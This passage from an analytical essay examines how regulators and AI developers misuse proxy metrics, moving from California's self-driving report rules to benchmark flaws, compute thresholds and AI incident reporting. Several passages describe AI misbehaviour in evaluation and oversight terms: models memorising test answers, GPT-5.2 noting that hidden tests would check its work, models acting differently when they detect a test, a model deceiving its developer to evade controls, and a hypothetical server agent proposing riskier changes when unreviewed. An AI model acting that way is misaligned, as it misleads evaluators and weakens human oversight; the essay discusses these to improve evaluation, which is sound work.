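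Parts of the rule suggest that it can be. Companies choose from a list of causes that includes software issues, construction and the actions of other road users, and the last two are not breakdowns. The performance of a car that misjudges gaps could also count as "degraded". But "degraded" suggests performance below the system's normal standard, and this car may be driving as well as it always does.

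The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. "Malfunction" ordinarily means that something did not work as designed. The California DMV wrote in its explanation of the rule that a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The department also asks for separate evidence, in the safety case, of "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". In the car industry, the first term covers hazards from faults, and the second covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The cyclist example belongs in the second group. A company that left the takeover out of its monthly report would have a good argument that it had followed the rule.

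The new rule could exclude some or all of the 69 driver takeovers in Google's first filing, which included all 13 simulated contacts, because it covers takeovers only where a malfunction lay behind them. It clearly covers the filing's 272 software-detected failures if they were malfunctions that affected the driving. Driver takeovers made up a larger share of later filings.

The incident with the cyclist would often be missing from the other reports too. No crash report would be required because the car did not crash. Hard braking by the driver would not have to be reported either, because she braked after taking control and the braking rule applies only in autonomous mode. An officer would issue a police notice only after seeing a traffic violation. The DMV can demand information about any incident it learns of, for example through a complaint or an online video, but in most cases it would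 have no reason to ask.

The wording leaves companies other choices about what to report. A driver may take over because of a cyclist without knowing that a sensor has just failed, and it is unclear whether she did so "in response to" the failure. A backup system may also handle a malfunction without the driver acting. One sentence of the rule requires companies to report all driving-task system failures, which seems to include this one, but the DMV's explanation requires a report only when the driver took over.

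The new rule closes one gap by requiring companies to report every driving-task system failure, including those they could previously omit because a simulation predicted no harm.

Each report also gives the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates the event to within about ten metres. The DMV can ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before the event. This makes it riskier for a company to misdescribe a failure it reports, but doesn't address failures it has classified as ordinary takeovers.

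Companies still have an incentive to lower their counts, and they can do so by making the software's self-checks less sensitive or by treating a fault as too minor to affect the driving. Drivers have less reason to worry about taking over as a precaution, because a takeover no longer adds to the total when the system is working properly. That addresses Google's 2014 warning and may be the best argument for the change.

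### Cars that stop in the road

For cars with nobody at the wheel, the California DMV counts immobilizations instead of disengagements. It defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which the car cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A stop in a parking bay does not count, however long it lasts.

A company has less room for judgement here than with system failures, since the test is whether someone had to move the car. Remote assistants complicate this because they can give a car advice or a new task but do not steer it. Suppose a car blocks a junction for 20 minutes until an assistant suggests another route and it drives away. Nobody retrieved it or drove it, so by the definition it was not immobilized. Yet the company must record on the report form how the car left the lane, and one of the listed answers is that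 it moved on a remote assistant's command. Companies could therefore reasonably differ on whether to report the event.

The definition also sets no minimum time, so a car that a technician drives away after two minutes counts, while the one that blocked the junction for 20 minutes may not. This gives a company that wants a low total a reason to keep trying remote advice before sending anyone out. Remote advice will often be the fastest solution, but when it fails, other road users wait longer.

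The reports show how serious each event was much better than the old filings did. They record how long the car was stopped and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfering with an emergency scene, or standing on railway tracks. They also record whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. Even if two companies have the same total, a reader can tell a brief stop from one that blocked an ambulance.

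### Hard braking

A company has to report hard braking by the self-driving system only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Braking counts as hard when it exceeds 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, or nearly 7 miles an hour.

This is the most objective of the new measures. A computer can find every qualifying event in the car's log without anyone judging whether the braking was necessary. The company also reports how the system classified the object it braked for. One option is "no recognized object", so repeated braking for nothing should be easy to spot.

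Hard braking can be the right response, for instance when a child runs into the road. The California DMV raised the reporting threshold from the one in its April draft because reports of harmless or appropriate braking could mislead the public about safety. A company could still report fewer events by making its cars brake more gently, which would be an improvement if they had been braking for shadows, but dangerous if it made them stop later for people.

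The DMV added the speed limit because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The rule therefore leaves out slower city streets, where many encounters with pedestrians and cyclists happen. Companies also do not report how many miles they drive on the faster roads, so the events cannot be converted into an accurate rate. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and brake hard once per 1,000 miles on roads that qualify. If one does 80% of its driving on such roads and the other 20%, they report 80 events and 20. Dividing by total miles would make the first company's cars look four times worse.

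### Miles, crashes and police notices

The new mileage reports fix the largest omission in the old ones by covering deployed cars. When a company's driving moves from its testing permits to its deployment permit, readers can now see the shift, whereas before those miles dropped out of the reports. But the reports give only total miles for each vehicle, with testing miles split by permit. They give a failure's location to within metres but, like the old filings, omit the miles driven on each kind of road. If a map shows twelve failures at one junction, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars passed it a hundred times or a hundred thousand.

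Companies now send the DMV the full report they file with the federal road safety regulator for each crash in California. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, California will still require reports under the order's June 2025 terms. The DMV may also ask for video and sensor data from before the collision. Companies have little freedom to redefine a crash, and outsiders can use state data on crashes and deployed cars' mileage to calculate each company's crash rate. They will still need to adjust that rate for where the cars drive.

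Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to a company when they see its car apparently break a traffic law in autonomous mode. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. These notices can record bad driving by a car that has no malfunction, and someone outside the company decides whether to write one. But officers see only a small part of the driving. The number of notices will depend on how many officers patrol the areas where a company drives and how willing they are to fill in the form, so a low total may reflect light policing.

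Improving the result on one of these measures can worsen the result on another. A company could avoid notices by programming its cars never to cross a solid line, even to get around a broken-down lorry, but some of those cars might then get stuck and be counted in the immobilization reports. Likewise, a company that made its cars brake too gently would risk more crashes. The old disengagement filings included no second measure that would reveal this kind of trade-off.

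### The safety case

The safety case comes closest to answering the question the California DMV has to settle when it decides on a permit, but it also leaves the company the most discretion. The DMV asks for evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety (risks particular to machine learning), cybersecurity and operational safety. The company also has to describe how it tests the system, maintains its fleet, investigates incidents and manages safety as an organisation.

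This allows a company to present evidence that a count leaves out. It can explain how its software handles cyclists, describe the simulations and road tests that support that explanation, and state what remains uncertain. An official can then ask whether the test conditions resemble those on the streets named in the application. But the company chooses which claims and evidence to include, and it has an incentive to make the document persuasive.

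The rules require the company to submit only a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. The DMV dropped the idea of collecting all the supporting evidence because it could be highly technical and voluminous. The department also does not prescribe a standard, because it says no single one covers self-driving systems, so each company states which standards and methods it used. The DMV is allowed, but not required, to consult outside experts, who could find weaknesses that its own staff miss.

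The public is likely to see even less. Companies mark what they consider confidential business information and supply a redacted version, which may be open to requests under the state's public records law. A San Francisco resident could look up Waymo's disengagements and challenge them, but would find it much harder to challenge a safety case with its key evidence redacted.

Keeping the safety case up to date is also difficult. The April 2025 draft would have required a company to send a revised case within ten business days of any material change. The California DMV removed this requirement after commenters complained that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. A company now describes its safety case when it applies for, renews or modifies a permit, or when the DMV asks.

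A company has to apply again to operate in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours, with a new vehicle model or at a speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, but not to use new driving software. Testing permits expire after two years, so companies have to submit a new description, but deployment permits have no expiry date under the California DMV's deployment rules. A company could therefore replace most of the software in its robotaxis without automatically having to send the DMV a new safety case. The department can ask for one at any time, but it would first need a reason to think the old one was out of date.

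### Start dates and publication

The new reporting duties took effect over five months. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, required crash reports from 28 April 2026, the day of adoption. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

The changeover seems to have left a gap in reporting. The last full set of disengagement reports covers driving up to 30 November 2025, and monthly reports of system failures began almost nine months later. Companies applying for driverless testing must report a year of system failures, which may fill part of the gap for the DMV, but the rules don't require regular reports on takeovers or failures during test driving in those months.

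The new rules do not require the DMV to publish what it receives. It used to post the disengagement reports online and could do the same with the new files. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have released any of the monthly or quarterly data.

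## What the case shows about approving AI systems on one score

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues used California's reports to illustrate a wider mistake in evaluating AI. A regulator collects data to monitor a system or enforce a rule, and readers then treat the data as a fair comparison between systems. Lin and colleagues divide the possible faults into five mismatches and pair each with something the evaluator should settle in advance. The table adds an example of each mismatch from the disengagement reports.

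| Mismatch | Example from California | What the evaluator should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event counted is not the quality people care about | Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash | Which capability is in question, and why the outcome represents it |
| Exposure: the number of chances for an event is unknown or unequal | Filings gave no miles by type of road | The denominator |
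| Domain: the claim goes beyond the conditions of the test | Readers compared suburban driving with San Francisco driving | The conditions to which the claim applies |
| Capture: companies record events differently | Apple reported every takeover, then only "important" ones | How someone logs and classifies each event |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | Only Waymo could run the simulations of its own takeovers | Who has the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are |

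The completed list is called an evaluation contract, a written statement of what must be true before a set of data can support a particular claim. The evaluator starts from the decision, such as whether a company may run cars in San Francisco without a driver, and works back to the evidence needed to make it. Readers of the disengagement reports instead started with a ratio and then looked for something it might mean.

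Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to decide what to record before a system goes into use, because outsiders may be unable to recover missing evidence later, such as the test cars' mileage on each type of road. They also accept that the company running a system usually has the best data about it and the strongest interest in the result. So they would keep the company involved, but add outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to the data.

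Lin and colleagues have proposed the contract but not tried it on any system, and they write that its usefulness outside driving needs further study. The contract doesn't specify how strong the link between an event and a capability has to be, so a company could fill in all five parts with weak answers. It would not have stopped the rankings by itself, since readers had already ignored the DMV's warning. A contract is more likely to work with a regulator or a company, which can refuse to make a decision until someone has filled it in.

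### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

Apple's disengagement rate depended on which takeovers its reviewers counted. The scoring rule in a test of an AI model can affect the result just as much, even when a computer applies it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and developers widely used it to show how well their models could program. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

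OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the fault with a function of another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

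The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Much of the gap between the leading models and a perfect score therefore came from the tests.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This made the flawed tests an even worse measure, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the function name the tests expect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible.

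At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited that test, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. AI-assisted review had flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human reviewers had flagged 34.1%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

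The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

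OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions as well as marketing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by setting an upper bound on the harm it could do. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

Outsiders could at least check these coding tests, because the problems and the original fixes were public. An engineer could read them and see that a correct answer had failed. Nobody outside Apple could check the takeovers it stopped reporting. But because the fixes to the coding problems were public, they also ended up in the training data.

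### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A proxy can also become less accurate as the technology changes, even if everyone measures it correctly. Several AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for how powerful the model is. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins.

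In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. On the discussion forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic had since clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the claim covered only "most" models.

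The figure matters because two state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier version also required a training cost above $100 million, but the final one adopted California's definition of covered models.

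Neither law treats compute as a safety score. A model doesn't fail by crossing the line, and nobody approves it for staying below. The line determines who has to do the following under SB 53:

- A developer that has trained a frontier model must publish a report on each new one it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents.
- If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement.

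New York requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that large developers must also file a statement of their identity and ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services.

A company with one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, and its framework still has to cover its frontier models. But SB 53 requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models. For other models, it only encourages developers to report incidents. Some of the best models of 2026 could therefore be exempt from both requirements, depending on how their compute is counted under the law. A company that builds a new model by modifying an older one must add the compute used for both.

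Better algorithms can bring a model below the law's compute threshold without making it less capable. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations one year and the next year's methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model will need only about 0.67 × 10^26, and the law won't cover it. Lowering the threshold would bring that model back under the law, along with smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 for that reason. He also said that leading models used about 10^27 operations, but Anthropic's statement four days later suggests that this figure was too high for many of them.

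SB 53 partly addresses this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. But it can't make those changes itself, and the definitions could become outdated between reviews if methods improve this quickly.

### What benchmark names promise

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Some measures lack it from the start because they never captured the quality they are named for. Bean, Kearns and colleagues looked for this problem in the tests researchers use for language models, which are AI systems that work with text.

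For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was intended to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its creators' conclusions.

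| What the review found | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested, among the papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Benchmarks that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Papers that gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Judging by the first two rows together, only about 41% of the papers defined their subject in a widely accepted way. Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often used contested definitions of terms such as "harmlessness", so two people can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it is harmless.

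Few of the AI evaluations reported uncertainty, and the ranking of Baidu above Waymo did not report it either. On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. A model that scores 78% may well be just as good, but a table sorted by score puts it lower.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered academic benchmarks and ended with papers from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the private tests that companies ran in 2026. Even so, nearly half of the reviewed papers gave no evidence that the score measured the intended ability, and people who used the disengagement rate to judge safety made the same omission.

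*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to check for that evidence. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and less strongly with scores on tests of something else. Disengagement rates do poorly on both checks. They had no consistent relationship with crashes across companies, and they varied with traffic and with how cautious the drivers were.

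### Incident counts as possible rankings

SB 53 and the RAISE Act will both produce counts of safety incidents at AI companies. Nobody appears to have ranked companies by these counts yet, so the danger that somebody will is inferred from what happened with autonomous vehicles.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. New York uses much the same list, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

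The first three should be rare and fairly easy to recognise. The fourth leaves the company to decide whether the model was deceiving it and whether the risk rose "materially", much as California left companies to decide whether safety required a takeover. The number reported also depends on how closely the company monitors its models. Suppose two companies each have five such incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely and catches four, while the other catches one. The more careful company would appear four times worse, just as a test-car company would look worse if it told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt.

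The reports would not help a reader correct for this. California's incident form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. According to IRMI, New York's covers the same items. Neither form covers how many people used the model or how many tasks it performed, so a company with a hundred times as many users could have more incidents even if its model were safer.

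The counts will probably also be small. If two equally busy companies have the same true incident rate and two incidents occur between them, there is an even chance that one company had both. A headline could then read "two incidents to none", although the companies are equally safe.

Different reporting deadlines could also produce different totals. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72 hours for reporting an incident with California's 15 days. A company may report an event in New York, decide a week later that it never qualified, and so not report it in California. A reader who finds two incidents in New York and one in California could easily think that California's count was incomplete.

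California has made it harder to rank AI developers by their incidents than the DMV made it to rank driving companies by their disengagements. The public can't get the incident reports under the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined figures each year. But there are so few large developers that readers may be able to match an incident to a news story. A company could also announce that none of the incidents was its own, which would put pressure on its rivals to do the same. That claim would resemble a driving company's report of no disengagements, but with even less information about how much the system had been used.

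Secrecy is also a drawback because nobody will be able to use combined figures to show that a particular company's cars still need a human, as Consumer Watchdog could with the disengagement reports. Publishing each company's incidents with its usage, monitoring methods and a description of each event would be more informative than a bare count or an anonymous total.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

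An AI laboratory can give every system the same test, which California never could. Two language models can attempt the same 500 problems with the same instructions and time limit, and testers can repeat the test as often as they like. The models' scores can't differ because one had easier problems, the way companies' disengagement rates could differ because one drove on easier roads.

A gap between two models' scores can come from one of them having seen the answers. A car that has driven a street many times gets better at that street, which is useful because it may drive there again, but a model that has memorised the fix to an old software fault may be no better at fixing new ones. Testers can write new problems and keep them private, but outsiders then have to trust the people who wrote them, which was part of the problem with Waymo's private simulations.

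A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on one SWE-bench Verified problem, wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" in its working notes. The model was only trying to pass, but a model that can recognise a test could also act more carefully in it than in use. A perfect safety score would then describe only how the model behaves when it detects a test. The nearest equivalent in driving is a company that chooses easier roads for its reported miles, but there the company, rather than the driving system, makes the choice, and it keeps a record of the route.

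The largest difference is how a score can eventually be checked against harm. After Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, analysts could compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Nobody can wait for enough of those incidents to calculate a rate, so tests have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can carry out the steps that would lead to the harm.

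### The case for a single threshold

Despite these problems, a single number has advantages for a regulator. Everyone knows it in advance, so a company can plan for it and an outsider may be able to check whether the company has met it. It is also harder to bargain over than the DMV's test of "unreasonable risk", which lets officials weigh all the evidence but also lets an applicant argue that its case is special. An official may find a number easier to defend than a judgement when a company has already hired staff and announced a launch date.

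SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider these advantages when it reviews the definition of a frontier model: how simple the definition is, how early a developer can tell whether it applies, and whether others can verify the answer. A definition based on compute is simple, and developers can tell early whether it applies to them. Verifying the answer is harder for outsiders, who had been guessing before Anthropic's disclosure.

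Westover and Sheffield face the same choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), where they look for a way to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does is the simplest option and leaves nothing to argue about, but it would also restrict work on safety. They prefer a narrower definition and accept that it will be harder to apply.

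In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting the measure to allow comparisons between developers and to inform safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

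In his reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
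|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. The second drawback is that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. The third, an instance of Goodhart's law, is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Ranking the two companies by loss would repeat the mistake people made with miles per disengagement.

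Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to prefer some limits over others, but these objections are strong. They don't rule out a threshold. A rough proxy can work well for prompting closer examination, because a mistake then means some extra paperwork or a delayed second look. Using it to end the examination is much riskier. A number used that way needs a fixed definition, known exposure, outside checking and a demonstrated link to harm.

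### A hypothetical gate

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and an engineer approves or rejects each change the agent proposes. The company wants to let the agent make changes without approval once engineers reject fewer than one in 1,000. Like a disengagement rate, this rejection rate measures how often a human steps in.

The company would first need a better definition of what to count. An engineer may reject a change because it would delete customers' data, or because she prefers another way of writing it. She may also correct a change and approve it without recording a rejection. The company could instead count every change that would have caused an outage, lost data or exposed private information. Two reviewers would apply written criteria to every rejection and correction, and the company would publish the total number of both. Nobody could change the criteria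 during the trial.

The next factor is exposure, or how often the agent makes each kind of change. Most changes are routine, such as restarting a program, but some move a whole database to a new system. Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's routine changes would do harm, compared with one in 100 of its database moves.

| | During the trial | In normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 9,900 | 8,000 |
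| Database moves | 100 | 2,000 |
| Expected harmful changes | 1.99 | 20.8 |
| Rate | One in about 5,000 | One in about 480 |

The same agent passes easily in the trial and fails badly in normal use. The gate should therefore apply to each kind of change separately. Testing a hundred database moves is also not enough, because even this agent would complete them all without causing harm 37% of the time.

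By the rule of three, the agent would need about 3,000 database moves with no harmful change to show that its rate is below one in 1,000. Even a good agent, with a true rate of one in 5,000, would fail that test 45% of the time. If the trial instead ran to 10,000 moves and allowed up to four harmful ones, the same agent would pass 95% of the time, while an agent with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass only 3% of the time. Few companies move that many databases, but this one could run the trial on copies, a great advantage over testing cars. It would have to show that the copies resembled its real systems.

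An outside auditor would need more than the final count. The auditor should see the full log of proposals, the engineers' decisions and the record of outages, since a harmful change that an engineer approved by mistake would show up in those records. The auditor should also choose some of the database moves, so the company can't train the agent on them in advance. In some rehearsals, the agent should have reason to believe its changes will take effect without review. If it proposes harmful changes more often in those rehearsals, the supervised results are too optimistic.

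The auditor must also be free to explain what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this can be. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could at least disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed hosting evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. In the server trial, the auditor could publish the counts by type of change without revealing any of the company's code.

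To test the link to harm, the company could first remove the approval step on servers where an outage does little damage and is easy to reverse. If the trial's estimate was right, 20,000 changes there should cause no more than about 20 harmful events. If they cause 60, the estimate was too low, and the company should restore the approval step while engineers find out why. One reason might be that the agent handles its own mistakes badly. During the trial, an engineer stops the first bad change, so nobody sees what the agent does next, just as supervised driving could reveal little about what Cruise's software would do after hitting someone.

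Some failures should block approval however good the agent's average score is. If the agent tries to delete the backups even once, the company has a fault to fix. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, the new system has to go through approval again, because the earlier trial was of a different system.
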